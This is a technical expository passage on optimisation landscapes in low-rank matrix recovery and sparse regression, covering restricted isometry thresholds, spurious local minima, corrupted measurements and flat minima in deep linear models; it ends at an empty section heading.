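A long-running debate in deep learning concerns flat minima rather than flat points that are not minima. Flatness matters partly because gradient descent with step size $\eta$ is unstable at a minimum if the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian there, a common measure of sharpness, exceeds $2/\eta$. *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Kamber and Parhi, 2025) gives an exact formula for this eigenvalue at every global minimum of a deep matrix product fitted to a known matrix in squared error. In a three-layer experiment, gradient descent started about $10^{-12}$ from a minimum. It moved away when the step size was above the stability threshold and converged otherwise.

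When the layers are scalars with product $a$, the formula reduces to twice the sum over layers of the squared product of the other layers. For $a = 4$, the layers $(2, 2)$ have sharpness 16 and $(8, 0.5)$ have sharpness 128.5. Mulayoff and Michaeli showed in 2020 that the lowest possible sharpness with $L$ layers is $2L\,|a|^{2(1-1/L)}$. For $a = 4$, this is 16 with two layers and about 38 with three, so here too the flattest solution gets sharper with depth.

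Which minima are flattest also depends on how sharpness is measured. For the target with diagonal $(11, 2, 1)$, Kamber and Parhi give the diagonal factors $(\sqrt{11}, \tfrac23, 1)$ and $(\sqrt{11}, 3, 1)$, which are not balanced but still have the lowest possible value, 44, for the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at a minimum. Only balanced factors have the lowest trace, because the trace includes the curvature in every direction, while the largest eigenvalue measures only the greatest curvature.

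Their setting cannot show whether flat minima generalise better, because all its minima have the same product. They cite a 2017 result of Dinh and colleagues that good minima of deep networks can be arbitrarily sharp. Weight decay can make all global minima equally flat. Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, proved that, for all but two values of a scalar target, the Hessian has the same eigenvalues at every global minimum of the penalised loss.

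The best evidence for flat minima comes from problems where many products fit the data. In *Flat minima generalize for low-rank matrix recovery*, Ding, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022) studied two-factor models with squared error, exact measurements and arbitrarily wide factors. They called a zero-error solution flat if it has the smallest trace of the Hessian among such solutions, after scaling for the sizes of the two factors. If the number of Gaussian measurements is at least a constant times the rank times the larger dimension of the true matrix, then with high probability every flat solution recovers that matrix exactly.

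The proof measures flatness by the scaled trace, which at a zero-error solution is a weighted sum of the squared entries of both factors. Minimising this sum over all factorisations of a given matrix yields a weighted nuclear norm, which favours low rank (the nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values). Restricted isometry then ensures that the true matrix has the smallest weighted nuclear norm among all matrices that fit the data. For a two-layer diagonal network with squared error, the same calculation gives a weighted sum of the absolute coefficients, which favours sparsity.

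All of these results concern minima. With corrupted readings and $m \le d$, the global minima of Ma and Fattahi's loss do not include the truth, so even the flattest of them fits the errors. Ding and colleagues prove a theorem for a fully observed matrix with a few wrong entries in each row and column, but their loss has an extra term that absorbs errors up to the true total size of the corruption. The true matrix is therefore a global minimum with zero loss, and flatness only has to distinguish it from the other global minima.

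## How restricted isometry guarantees global optima in low-rank matrix recovery

The product of two narrow matrices has rank at most the width of the factors. Restricted isometry controls matrices of low rank, so in this model it controls every matrix the weights can produce. A diagonal network, by contrast, can represent every coefficient vector, including those that fit the errors.

In the simplest version, the unknown $X^\star$ is an $n \times n$ positive semidefinite matrix of rank $r$, so it equals $U^\star U^{\star\top}$ for some $n \times r$ matrix $U^\star$. The measurements are exact, and training minimises

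$$F(U) = \tfrac12 \,\bigl\| \mathcal{A}(UU^\top - X^\star) \bigr\|_2^2$$

over $n \times r$ matrices $U$. For $n = 100$ and $r = 2$, this means 200 weights in place of 10,000 matrix entries. The number of columns of $U$ is the search rank, which for now equals the true rank.

### Why a wrong stationary point has a way down

Let $E = UU^\top - X^\star$ be the error of a candidate $U$. Both terms have rank at most $r$, so $E$ has rank at most $2r$. Restricted isometry at rank $2r$, with any constant $\delta < 1$, ensures that the measurements distinguish any two matrices of rank at most $r$. The global minima are therefore exactly the true solutions, and the only remaining obstacles are false minima and saddles.

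The clearest argument against false minima comes from Ge, Jin and Zheng (2017), in *No Spurious Local Minima in Nonconvex Low Rank Problems*. They test a single direction at each wrong candidate, the one that points along the line through the nearest true solution. For any orthogonal matrix $R$, $U^\star R$ has the same product as $U^\star$, so they choose the $R$ that brings $U^\star R$ closest to $U$ and set $\Delta = U - U^\star R$. Multiplying out $(U - \Delta)(U - \Delta)^\top = X^\star$ gives

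$$U\Delta^\top + \Delta U^\top = E + \Delta\Delta^\top .$$

The left side is the first-order change of the product when $U$ moves along $\Delta$. At a stationary point the slope of the loss in this direction is zero, which means

$$\langle \mathcal{A}(E),\, \mathcal{A}(E) + \mathcal{A}(\Delta\Delta^\top) \rangle = 0 .$$

The second derivative along $\Delta$ is $\|\mathcal{A}(E + \Delta\Delta^\top)\|_2^2 + 2\langle \mathcal{A}(E), \mathcal{A}(\Delta\Delta^\top)\rangle$. Substituting the condition above turns it into

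$$\|\mathcal{A}(\Delta\Delta^\top)\|_2^2 - 3\,\|\mathcal{A}(E)\|_2^2 .$$

Restricted isometry applies to both matrices, since $\Delta\Delta^\top$ has rank at most $r$. Ge and colleagues also prove that $\|\Delta\Delta^\top\|_F^2 \le 2\|E\|_F^2$. The second derivative is therefore at most

$$2(1+\delta)\|E\|_F^2 - 3(1-\delta)\|E\|_F^2 = -(1 - 5\delta)\,\|E\|_F^2 .$$

If $\delta < 1/5$, this is negative unless $E = 0$. Every stationary point with $E \neq 0$ then has a direction in which the loss curves downward, so it is a strict saddle or a local maximum, and the loss has no false minima. There can be far fewer measurements than matrix entries, because the proof uses only the fact that the measurements approximately preserve the lengths of matrices of rank at most $2r$.

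The smallest example has $X^\star = 1$, a single weight $u$ and a perfect measurement ($\delta = 0$). At $u = 0$, both $\Delta\Delta^\top$ and $\|E\|_F$ equal 1, so the formula gives $1 - 3 = -2$. This matches the second derivative at $u = 0$ of the loss $\tfrac12(u^2-1)^2 = \tfrac12 - u^2 + \tfrac12 u^4$.

### The first guarantee

The threshold $1/5$ first appeared a year earlier, when Bhojanapalli, Neyshabur and Srebro (2016), in *Global Optimality of Local Search for Low Rank Matrix Recovery*, proved that under this condition every local minimum recovers $X^\star$ exactly. Their proof is longer. At any stationary point, the part of the error in the column space of $U$ has norm at most $\delta\|E\|_F$, so almost all of the error lies outside that space. The second-order condition at a local minimum bounds the part outside the space in terms of the part inside it, and for small $\delta$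 the two bounds contradict each other unless $E = 0$.

They also showed that for $\delta < 1/10$, the most negative eigenvalue of the Hessian at a wrong stationary point has magnitude at least proportional to the smallest non-zero singular value of $X^\star$. With this curvature, gradient descent with added noise gets arbitrarily close to a true solution from a random start in a polynomial number of steps. In their experiments with $100 \times 100$ matrices of rank 1 to 20, gradient descent began to succeed at about $2nr$ Gaussian measurements, which is 2,000 for rank 10. Starting from a singular value decomposition of the data, which earlier theory required, worked no better than starting at random.

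Badly unbalanced factors can produce the same rectangular matrix $UV^\top$ as balanced ones, as in any layered model. Ge and colleagues remove this freedom by adding the penalty $\tfrac18\|U^\top U - V^\top V\|_F^2$, then stack $U$ on top of $V$ to obtain a symmetric problem. The same direction $\Delta$ then works, but requires a stricter restricted isometry constant of $1/20$.

McRae and Zhang (2026), in *Sharp recovery and landscape guarantees for the nonconvex matrix LASSO*, proved that for exact data and a correct search rank, $\delta < 1/2$ is enough for $UV^\top$ without the balancing penalty.

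### Counterexamples at one half

The restricted condition number, $(1+\delta)/(1-\delta)$, is the ratio between the largest and smallest values of $\|\mathcal{A}(X)\|_2^2$ over low-rank matrices of length 1. The early theorems require $\delta$ below $1/5$, which keeps this ratio below 1.5, while Zhang and colleagues put the usual range for linear maps in real applications at 100 to 10,000.

In the same 2018 paper, they showed how far the theorems could possibly extend. Their example has $X^\star = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0)$ and three measurements of a symmetric $2 \times 2$ matrix $X$:

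$$\sqrt2\,X_{11} + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2} X_{22}, \qquad \sqrt6\,X_{12}, \qquad \sqrt{\tfrac32}\,X_{22}.$$

Three linear equations determine the three unknown entries, so anyone can solve this problem by hand. The squared length of the measurements is always between 1 and 3 times $\|X\|_F^2$, which after rescaling is restricted isometry with $\delta = 1/2$. With the factor $u = (a, b)$, the sum of squared errors is

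$$2(1 - a^2)^2 + 8a^2b^2 - 2b^2 + 2b^4 .$$

The true solutions are $(\pm 1, 0)$, with loss 0. At $(0, 1/\sqrt2)$ the loss is $3/2$, the gradient is zero, and the second derivatives are 0 in $a$ and 8 in $b$. Zhang and colleagues ran stochastic gradient descent for 1,000 steps from each of 100,000 random starts, and 12.1% of the runs failed because they got stuck near such a point.

They call the point a local minimum, but it is a non-strict saddle. Along the curve $b^2 = \tfrac12 - 2a^2$, the loss is $\tfrac32 - 6a^4$, so it falls by only 0.0006 at $a = 0.1$. Raising the coefficient $\sqrt6$ to $\sqrt7$ makes the measurements slightly less even and turns the point into a spurious local minimum. The second derivative in $a$ becomes 1 instead of 0, and the constant $\delta$ rises to $5/9$.

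Such cases are common in the sense that, for almost any pair of vectors $x$ and $z$, Zhang and colleagues construct measurements that satisfy restricted isometry with some $\delta < 1$ and make $x$ a strict false minimum when the true matrix is $zz^\top$. On one instance built to contain a false minimum, stochastic gradient descent always found the true matrix, and on another it failed in 59 of 1,000 runs.

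### The sharp threshold

The gap between $1/5$ and $1/2$ closed in two steps. Zhang, Sojoudi and Lavaei (2019) proved in *Sharp Restricted Isometry Bounds for the Inexistence of Spurious Local Minima* that $\delta < 1/2$ suffices when the truth has rank one. They did this by searching for the counterexample with the smallest constant. Even checking the restricted isometry of given measurements is computationally hard, but if the wrong candidate and the truth are fixed, the conditions of zero gradient and no negative curvature are linear in $\mathcal{A}^\top\mathcal{A}$, and finding the most even measurements that satisfy them is a convex problem. The smallest constant over all pairs of candidate and truth is $1/2$.

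Richard Zhang, first author on both papers, then extended the result to every rank in *Sharp Global Guarantees for Nonconvex Low-Rank Matrix Recovery in the Overparameterized Regime* (2021), again under the condition $\delta < 1/2$ at rank $2r$. The standard bound on the number of Gaussian measurements grows like $1/\delta^2$, so moving from $1/5$ to $1/2$ reduces the bound by a factor of about six.

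Above $1/2$, a guarantee is still possible near the truth. Zhang, Sojoudi and Lavaei proved for rank one that no false minimum has a relative error $\|E\|_F/\|X^\star\|_F$ of at most $\epsilon$ if

$$\delta < \sqrt{1 - \frac{\epsilon^2}{2(1-\epsilon)}}, \qquad \epsilon \le 0.618 .$$

For $\epsilon = 0.5$, the limit on $\delta$ is about 0.87. An algorithm that starts with a low enough loss and never raises it can't leave this region, so it recovers the true matrix.

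When every measurement has a small error, the global minimum moves away from the true matrix, but at the correct rank all local minima can still stay close to the truth. *Noisy Low-rank Matrix Optimization* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2023) proves this for a broad class of smooth losses when $\delta < 1/3$, within a distance that shrinks as the noise does. For squared error, earlier work cited in that paper raises the threshold to $1/2$.

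### A search rank above the true rank

In practice the true rank $r^\star$ is often unknown, and people choose a search rank $r$ that is safely larger. Zhang's 2021 theorem covers this case too. There are no false minima for exact data if restricted isometry holds at rank $r + r^\star$ with

$$\delta < \frac{1}{1 + \sqrt{r^\star / r}} .$$

| Search rank | Limit on $\delta$ | Limit on the condition number | Rank at which isometry must hold |
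|---|---|---|---|
| $r^\star$ | 0.50 | 3 | $2r^\star$ |
| $4r^\star$ | 0.67 | 5 | $5r^\star$ |
| $25r^\star$ | 0.83 | 11 | $26r^\star$ |
| $100r^\star$ | 0.91 | 21 | $101r^\star$ |

Adding columns to the factor matrix can remove a spurious local minimum that exists when the number of columns equals the true rank. Zhang ran stochastic gradient descent on a $4 \times 4$ version of the counterexample at $\delta = 1/2$. It failed in 11 of 100 runs when the factor had one column and in none when it had two.

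The last two columns of the table show a tradeoff. A larger search rank allows a higher condition number, but the condition number must then hold for matrices of higher rank, where it can only be equal or worse. This tradeoff disappears if the loss is equally well conditioned on matrices of every rank. *Improved Global Guarantees for the Nonconvex Burer–Monteiro Factorization via Rank Overparameterization* (Zhang, 2022) makes that assumption and finds that a condition number $\kappa$ requires $r > \tfrac14(\kappa - 1)^2 r^\star$. For $\kappa = 100$, the search rank must be about 2,450 times the true rank, which helps only if the matrix's dimensions are much larger than the search rank.

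Without that assumption, a larger search rank can introduce a false minimum. McRae and Zhang construct measurements that preserve lengths except along one matrix $G$, which they shrink. Half the squared length of $G$ lies along the truth, and the other half is spread evenly over several directions orthogonal to it. Low-rank matrices can't line up with $G$ completely, so they undergo only part of the distortion. For example, suppose the truth has rank one, there are four other directions, and the full condition number is 6. For search ranks 1, 2 and 3, the relevant condition numbers are about 2.1, 2.7 and 3.7, below the respective limits of 3, 3.8 and 4.5. For search rank 4, the condition number is 6, above the limit of 5, and there is a false minimum whose product is orthogonal to the truth.

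The effect also occurs outside constructed examples. McRae and Zhang took 475 Gaussian measurements of $50 \times 51$ matrices of rank 2 and ran a second-order method from random starts. The method recovered the true matrix at search rank 2, ended in false minima at some slightly larger search ranks, and succeeded again at still larger ones. McRae and Zhang do not explain this pattern.

Global minima are much less sensitive to the search rank. *Sharp Restricted Isometry Thresholds for Global Minima of Rank-Restricted Matrix LASSO* (Zhang, 2026) studies squared error with a nuclear norm penalty. If isometry holds at rank $2r^\star$ with $\delta < 1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$, every global minimum is close to the truth at every search rank from $r^\star$ upwards, and with exact data the error goes to zero as the penalty does. So when $\delta$ at rank $2r^\star$ lies between 0.5 and 0.71, the global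 minima are close to the truth, but false minima may exist, and the theorem does not show how to reach the global ones.

### Corrupted measurements and the $\ell_1$ loss

The $\ell_1$ loss is also the natural choice when some measurements are grossly wrong. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Nonconvex Robust Low-rank Matrix Recovery*, apply it to the product $UU^\top$, where $U$ has as many columns as the true rank. They allow a fraction $p < 1/2$ of the measurements to be wrong by any amount.

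Absolute errors call for a different form of restricted isometry, in which the average absolute measurement of a low-rank matrix is nearly proportional to its Frobenius norm. For Gaussian measurements the factor is again about 0.80, and the condition is

$$(0.80 - \delta)\,\|X\|_F \;\le\; \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m |\langle A_i, X\rangle| \;\le\; (0.80 + \delta)\,\|X\|_F$$

for every $X$ of rank at most $2r$. This is called the $\ell_1/\ell_2$ form because it compares an $\ell_1$ average with an ordinary length. It can hold where the usual form fails. As McRae (2024), in *Low solution rank of the matrix LASSO under RIP*, points out, random measurement matrices of rank one satisfy it with a number of measurements of order $r$ times the sum of the dimensions, although they don't satisfy the squared version. Such matrices are also much cheaper to store than dense Gaussian ones.

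The proof that the truth is the global minimum repeats the vote between clean and corrupted measurements that made every true solution a minimum in regression with abundant data, with the candidate's error $E$ in place of the change in the coefficients. Li and colleagues assume the $\ell_1/\ell_2$ property for all the measurements and also for the clean ones alone. The loss therefore exceeds its value at the truth by at least

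$$\bigl[\,0.80\,(1 - 2p) - (3 - 2p)\,\delta\,\bigr]\,\|E\|_F .$$

This is positive for $\delta$ below about 0.23 when 10% of the measurements are corrupted, and below about 0.07 when 40% are. Regression without a sparsity constraint needs a clean majority in all $d$ directions, but low-rank recovery needs one only for matrices of rank at most $2r$. On the order of $nr$ Gaussian measurements are enough for this, while covering all matrices would require on the order of $n^2$.

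This part of the result is global because it compares the truth with every other $U$, but the result about the algorithm is local. Li and colleagues show that the loss is sharp, meaning that it exceeds its minimum by at least $\alpha$ times the distance to the nearest global minimum, for some $\alpha > 0$. They also show that it is weakly convex, meaning that adding $\tfrac{\tau}{2}\|U\|_F^2$ makes it convex for some $\tau$. Suppose a stationary point lies at distance $D > 0$ from the nearest global minimum. Its loss is at least $\alpha D$ above the minimum by sharpness, and at most $\tfrac{\tau}{2}D^2$ above it by weak convexity. So $D$ is at least $2\alpha/\tau$, and the only stationary points closer than that to a true solution are the true solutions themselves.

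For a single weight and the loss $|u^2 - 1|$, the slope $\alpha$ is 1 and $\tau$ is 2, so the radius is 1. The nearest other stationary point to $u = 1$ is $u = 0$, exactly that distance away. If the subgradient method starts close enough to a true solution and uses geometrically shrinking steps, the distance stays below a bound that shrinks by a constant factor per step. Further away, the argument does not rule out false minima. Kinks can cause them even with exact data and the correct rank, as the earlier example $|ac| + |bc - 1|$ shows for a rectangular product without a balancing term.

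### Non-negative factors

Clustering and image analysis often need factors with no negative entries. The usual method is gradient descent that resets any negative weight to zero after each step, and it often works about as well as the unconstrained version. However, the landscape results do not carry over to non-negative factors, even for nearly perfect measurements. *Nonnegative Low-rank Matrix Recovery Can Have Spurious Local Minima* (Zhang, 2026) proves that for every search rank $r \ge r^\star$ and arbitrarily small $\delta > 0$, there are measurements that satisfy restricted isometry with constant $\delta$ but still produce a strict false minimum among non-negative factors.

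In the smallest case the truth is $\mathrm{diag}(1, 0)$ and the factor is $u = (a, b)$ with $a, b \ge 0$. With perfect measurements the loss is

$$\tfrac12(a^2 - 1)^2 + a^2b^2 + \tfrac12 b^4 ,$$

which has no false minima. Zhang's construction, with one of its parameters set to 1, adds the term $\alpha^2(a^2 - 1)(b^2 - 2ab)$, and the isometry constant becomes $\sqrt3\,\alpha^2$. At the point $(0, \alpha)$, the slope in $b$ is zero and the second derivative in $b$ is $4\alpha^2$, while the slope in $a$ is $2\alpha^3$. Raising $a$ therefore raises the loss, and the constraint forbids lowering it.

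Without the constraint, the weights would move to negative $a$ and reach the true solution $(-1, 0)$. The perfect loss falls only at second order as $a$ moves away from the boundary, so even a slight upward slope outweighs this decrease close to the boundary. A small disturbance that would only shift a saddle in the unconstrained problem can therefore create a minimum here.

The false minimum can be very shallow. For $\alpha = 0.1$, the constant $\delta$ is about 0.017 and the loss at the false minimum is about 0.49995. If $a$ increases while $b$ stays fixed, the loss rises by only about one millionth before it starts to fall at $a \approx 0.001$. The theorem shows that restricted isometry can't rule out false minima, but it doesn't show that projected gradient descent usually ends in one.

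With true rank 2 or more, perfect measurements do not rule out false minima either. Suppose three identical points belong to one cluster and a fourth point to another. The matrix to factorise has a $3 \times 3$ block of ones and a single 1 in the last diagonal position, and the correct factor assigns the rows $(1,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Suppose instead that the first three points have the row $(1/\sqrt2, 1/\sqrt2)$ and the fourth has $(0,0)$. This reproduces the large block but gives 0 instead of 1 for the last entry. Without the non-negativity constraint, an algorithm could lower the loss by changing the last row to $(t, -t)$ for small $t$, which is orthogonal to the other rows. Any non-negative change makes the last row overlap with the other three, and the resulting errors raise the loss by more than the improved last entry lowers it. Zhang proves that this is a false minimum,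 and that for larger clusters the same happens at search ranks above the true rank, as long as the large cluster has more points than the factor has columns.

### Escaping by a simulated lift

Lifting can help an algorithm escape false minima by enlarging the problem. It combines all the weights into one vector $x$, then replaces $x$ with the tensor $x \otimes x \otimes \cdots \otimes x$, the array of all products of its entries. If every entry of that array may vary freely, some false minima become strict saddles, which the algorithm can leave along directions that are unavailable in the original problem. The lifted problem is too large to be practical, since 200 weights lifted to order three become 8 million.

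Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Minima Provably in Non-convex Matrix Sensing*, obtain the direction without building the array. A step in the lifted space usually leads to a sum of several tensor powers, which corresponds to no single setting of the original weights, so they derive conditions under which projecting back to the original weights works and strictly lowers the loss. Sometimes one lifted step is enough. Otherwise the method needs several steps of truncated, projected gradient descent, but they again derive a formula for the end point, so the algorithm never computes in the larger space.

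In a test on the counterexample with $\delta = 1/2$, the method jumped from $(0, 1/\sqrt2)$ to a point close to the true solution, and ordinary gradient descent then converged. Gradient descent alone stayed at $(0, 1/\sqrt2)$, and stochastic gradient descent did not leave the region in the number of steps allotted. The guarantee applies to exact measurements and squared error.

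## Why the guarantee fails for deep linear models

Restricted isometry covers every matrix that narrow factors can produce. A diagonal network can produce both sparse and dense vectors, and restricted isometry covers only the sparse ones. When the data are corrupted and measurements are few, some of the dense vectors fit the data better than the true solution does.

### When the truth is a minimum

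Because the entrywise product is an open map, a true solution is a local minimum of the weights exactly when $\theta^\star$ minimises the loss $f$ over all coefficient vectors. The layers therefore drop out of the problem. Let $S$ be the set of measurements with a non-zero error. Moving the coefficients from $\theta^\star$ to $\theta^\star + u$ changes the loss by

$$\frac1m \Bigl[\, \sum_{i \notin S} |\langle x_i, u\rangle| + \sum_{i \in S} \bigl( |\langle x_i, u\rangle - \varepsilon_i| - |\varepsilon_i| \bigr) \Bigr].$$

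If $u$ is small, each term in the second sum equals $-\operatorname{sign}(\varepsilon_i)\langle x_i, u\rangle$. A convex loss that does not fall for small steps does not fall for large ones either, so $\theta^\star$ minimises $f$ exactly when

$$\sum_{i \notin S} |\langle x_i, u\rangle| \;\ge\; \sum_{i \in S} \operatorname{sign}(\varepsilon_i)\,\langle x_i, u\rangle \qquad \text{for every } u \in \mathbb{R}^d .$$

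The left side is the error the change adds on the clean measurements, and the right side is the error it removes on the corrupted ones. In the three-measurement example, the change $u = (-1, 2, 2)$ gives 0 on the left and 3 on the right.

The sizes of the errors do not appear in the condition, only their signs and positions.

The same condition has a second form, which comes from setting a subgradient to zero. There must be numbers $a_i$ between $-1$ and 1 such that

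$$\sum_{i \in S} \operatorname{sign}(\varepsilon_i)\, x_i \;=\; \sum_{i \notin S} a_i x_i .$$

If $m \le d$, Gaussian inputs are linearly independent, so no such numbers exist when there is any error.

### Sparse changes and dense changes

Two $k$-sparse vectors differ by a vector with at most $2k$ non-zero entries. Once $m$ exceeds a constant times $k\log(d/k)/(1-2p)^2$, changing the truth by any such vector raises the loss on the clean measurements by more than it can lower the loss on the corrupted ones. (This requires restricted isometry in its absolute-value form, as in robust matrix recovery, which Gaussian inputs satisfy at the same order of $m$.) The truth therefore has a lower loss than any other $k$-sparse vector.

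The condition for a minimum also has to hold for dense changes. Ma and Fattahi's motivating example has 500 coefficients and 270 clean measurements, so the changes that leave all the clean predictions exact form a 230-dimensional space. Each non-zero change in that space has at least 271 non-zero entries, since any 270 columns of a Gaussian matrix with 270 rows are linearly independent. Restricted isometry does not rule out these changes because they are not sparse.

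The strongest evidence that the set of candidates is the cause comes from *Compressed Sensing with Adversarial Sparse Noise via L1 Regression* (Karmalkar and Price, 2018), which proves two guarantees for minimising the $\ell_1$ loss with the same kind of inputs and errors. The guarantee for minimising over all vectors needs on the order of $d$ Gaussian measurements. If the minimisation is restricted to vectors whose absolute entries add up to at most a fixed limit, on the order of $k\log(d/k)$ measurements are enough.

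### The gap in numbers

Suppose there are $d = 10{,}000$ coefficients, $k = 10$ of them are non-zero, and 10% of the measurements are corrupted. The table sets all the unknown constants to 1, so it gives scales rather than actual requirements.

| Property | Changes $u$ it concerns | Order of $m$ | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted isometry | sparse | $k\log(d/k)$ | 69 |
| Truth beats all other $k$-sparse vectors | sparse | $k\log(d/k)/(1-2p)^2$ | 108 |
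| Truth is a global minimum | all | $d/(1-2p)^2$ | 15,625 |

The constants for restricted isometry can be large. Candès and Tao (2004) computed explicit ones for Gaussian matrices in *Decoding by Linear Programming*. With half as many measurements as unknowns, their theorem covers vectors with at most 0.023% non-zero entries, or about two in 10,000. They call these bounds overly pessimistic, and in their experiments recovery worked with about 17% non-zero entries.

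The constant for the bottom row can be found almost exactly using a reduction that Candès and Tao describe. If $m > d$, choose a matrix $F$ with $m - d$ rows such that $FX = 0$. Multiplying the readings by $F$ eliminates the coefficients and leaves $Fy = F\varepsilon$. Minimising the $\ell_1$ loss is then the same as finding the error vector with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm (the sum of absolute entries) among those consistent with $Fy$. Restricted isometry of $F$ helps here, but it concerns the sparse error vector, not sparse coefficients. If $m \le d$ and the inputs are independent, no such $F$ exists.

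The problem is now to recover a vector of length $m$ with $pm$ non-zero entries from $m - d$ Gaussian measurements. In large dimensions, minimising the $\ell_1$ norm succeeds if $(m-d)/m$ is above

$$\psi(p) = \min_{\tau \ge 0} \Bigl\{ p\,(1 + \tau^2) + 2(1-p)\int_\tau^\infty (z - \tau)^2\, \varphi(z)\,dz \Bigr\}$$

and fails if it is below, where $\varphi$ is the standard Gaussian density.

| Corrupted fraction $p$ | Measurements per coefficient for the truth to be a minimum |
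|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 |
| 20% | 2.0 |
| 40% | 4.0 |
| 50% | 5.9 |

For $d = 10{,}000$ and $p = 10\%$, the true solution becomes a minimum at about 14,900 measurements. In the motivating example, the threshold is about 745 measurements, and only 300 are available. Candès and Tao's simulations fit the formula fairly well. With two measurements per coefficient, recovery always succeeded up to about 17% corruption, compared with 19% from the formula. With four, it always succeeded up to about 34%, compared with 40% from the formula.

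The last row of the table also shows that a clean majority is not necessary. Ma and Fattahi's bound assumes that a change lowers the loss on every corrupted measurement, but about half of the random errors have the wrong sign for that. In *The Limits of Error Correction with lp Decoding*, Wang, Xu and Tang (2010) cite the sharp result for errors with fixed positions and signs: the $\ell_1$ loss tolerates any fraction of corrupted measurements below 1, given enough measurements per coefficient.

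### Exact data

Without errors, the truth has zero loss, so every true solution is a global minimum and a stationary point. The landscape is still not benign when $m < d$, because other vectors also have zero loss. These are $\theta^\star + u$ for every nonzero $u$ that all the measurements map to zero, and they form a family of $d - m$ dimensions. With 1,000 measurements of 10,000 coefficients, the family has 9,000 dimensions.

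The first two measurements of the earlier example show this with exact data. For $x_1 = (2,1,0)$, $x_2 = (2,0,1)$ and readings of 2 and 2, the vectors that fit are

$$(1 - s,\; 2s,\; 2s) \quad \text{for any number } s,$$

and the truth is at $s = 0$. Gradient descent on squared error in a one-layer model, started at zero, goes to the shortest vector in the family, $(\tfrac89, \tfrac29, \tfrac29)$, which is not the truth.

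Every member of this family has zero loss, so minimising the loss cannot single out the true solution, even though restricted isometry at sparsity $2k$ makes that solution the only $k$-sparse member.

Something else has to favour sparse vectors. Candès and Tao proved that, under a stricter isometry condition, the truth is the only vector with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm among those that fit exact data. The condition holds if the isometry constants at sparsity $k$, $2k$ and $3k$ add up to less than $1/4$. In the example, the $\ell_1$ norm is $|1 - s| + 4|s|$, which is smallest at $s = 0$.

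Their proof constructs a combination of the inputs that certifies the answer. Here it is

$$\tfrac14 x_1 + \tfrac14 x_2 = (1, \tfrac14, \tfrac14).$$

Every vector $\theta$ that fits the data has an inner product of $\tfrac14 \cdot 2 + \tfrac14 \cdot 2 = 1$ with this combination. That inner product is at most $|\theta_1| + \tfrac14|\theta_2| + \tfrac14|\theta_3|$, so the $\ell_1$ norm of $\theta$ is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if $\theta_2 = \theta_3 = 0$. In general, this argument requires a combination that equals the sign of $\theta^\star$ on the support of $\theta^\star$ and lies strictly between $-1$ and 1 elsewhere, and restricted isometry ensures that one exists.

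### The comparison with matrix recovery

Ma and Fattahi present their Theorem 1 as a stark contrast with robust low-rank matrix recovery, where restricted isometry makes the true solutions coincide with the global minima. The theorem is correct, but the two settings differ in more than the number of layers. In the matrix results they cite, the model's factors limit the rank, while nothing limits the sparsity of a diagonal network. The number of layers does not affect the outcome, since the theorem also covers a single layer.

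A fairer comparison is with a matrix model whose search rank is much too large, and the guarantee fails there in the same way. Ma and Fattahi (2023), in *Can Learning Be Explained By Local Optimality In Robust Low-rank Matrix Recovery?*, studied the $\ell_1$ loss for two factors with Gaussian measurements, some of them corrupted. For a symmetric $d \times d$ matrix of rank $r$, the true solutions become global minima only when the number of measurements $m$ reaches the order of $d$ times the search rank. When $m$ is between order $dr$ and that order, they are all strict saddles. For a $100 \times 100$ matrix of rank 2, $d$ times the search rank is 200 at the correct search rank and 10,000 at search rank 100, where the factors can produce any positive semidefinite matrix.

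When the two factors $W_1$ and $W_2$ are independent, their ranks play the same role as free coordinates in a diagonal network. To first order, the product can change only by matrices of rank at most $\operatorname{rank}(W_1) + \operatorname{rank}(W_2)$. Ma and Fattahi show that when data are scarce relative to the search rank, a true solution is a strict saddle if the sum of its factors' ranks is small, and is not stationary if that sum is close to the maximum.

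Their results on matrix completion, where each measurement reveals one entry of the matrix, show that true solutions can fail to be local minima even when every entry is observed. Suppose the matrix is symmetric, the search rank exceeds the true rank by one, and a positive error corrupts one diagonal entry. Then no true solution is a local minimum. A matrix whose only non-zero entry is at the corrupted position has rank one, so the model can add it to the true matrix. If the added entry is small and positive, the fit to the corrupted measurement improves and the fit to the others doesn't change, so the loss falls.

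A narrow layer limits the rank of a matrix without fixing which directions the matrix uses, so training can still adjust them. Vectors still differ from matrices here, because limiting a diagonal network to 10 active coordinates out of 10,000 through its architecture would mean choosing the coordinates in advance, from about $3 \times 10^{33}$ possible sets. Sparse regression therefore needs a constraint, a penalty or some property of the training algorithm to restrict the candidates.

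Ma and Fattahi also conclude that one-layer models are unsuitable for robust regression. This holds for the plain $\ell_1$ loss when data are scarce. But Karmalkar and Price's method, a one-layer model with a convex loss, recovers the truth from scarce data because it limits the $\ell_1$ norm.

Depth affects how quickly the weights can produce the dense changes. At the balanced solution of $N \ge 2$ layers, these changes lower the loss only at order $N$ in the size of the weight perturbation, so the solution can be stationary and very flat even when the truth is far from being a minimum.

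### The price of more measurements

The direct remedy is to collect more measurements than coefficients, by the factors in the table above. The problem is then no longer over-parameterised, and the sparsity of the true solution has not reduced the number of measurements needed.

If an opponent who sees the inputs chooses the errors, the requirement is stricter. For a given change $u$, the worst choice is to corrupt the measurements with the largest $|\langle x_i, u\rangle|$. With many Gaussian measurements, these values are distributed like the absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable. The largest ones outweigh the rest when they account for more than half of the total, which happens when the cut-off $t$ satisfies

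$$e^{-t^2/2} = \tfrac12, \qquad t = \sqrt{2\log 2} \approx 1.18 .$$

A fraction 0.239 of the values lie beyond this cut-off. Karmalkar and Price prove that the $\ell_1$ loss recovers the truth when the fraction of corrupted measurements is below 0.239 and can fail when it is above. They leave open whether any efficient algorithm tolerates every corrupted fraction up to one half.

Wang and colleagues show that raising the absolute errors to a power $q < 1$ increases the adversarial threshold, which approaches one half as $q$ goes to zero. The result also requires more measurements than coefficients ($m > d$), and the loss is no longer convex. When $m \le d$ and some readings are wrong, no loss that depends only on the prediction errors can make the truth optimal, because another vector predicts every reading exactly.

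### The price of limiting sparsity

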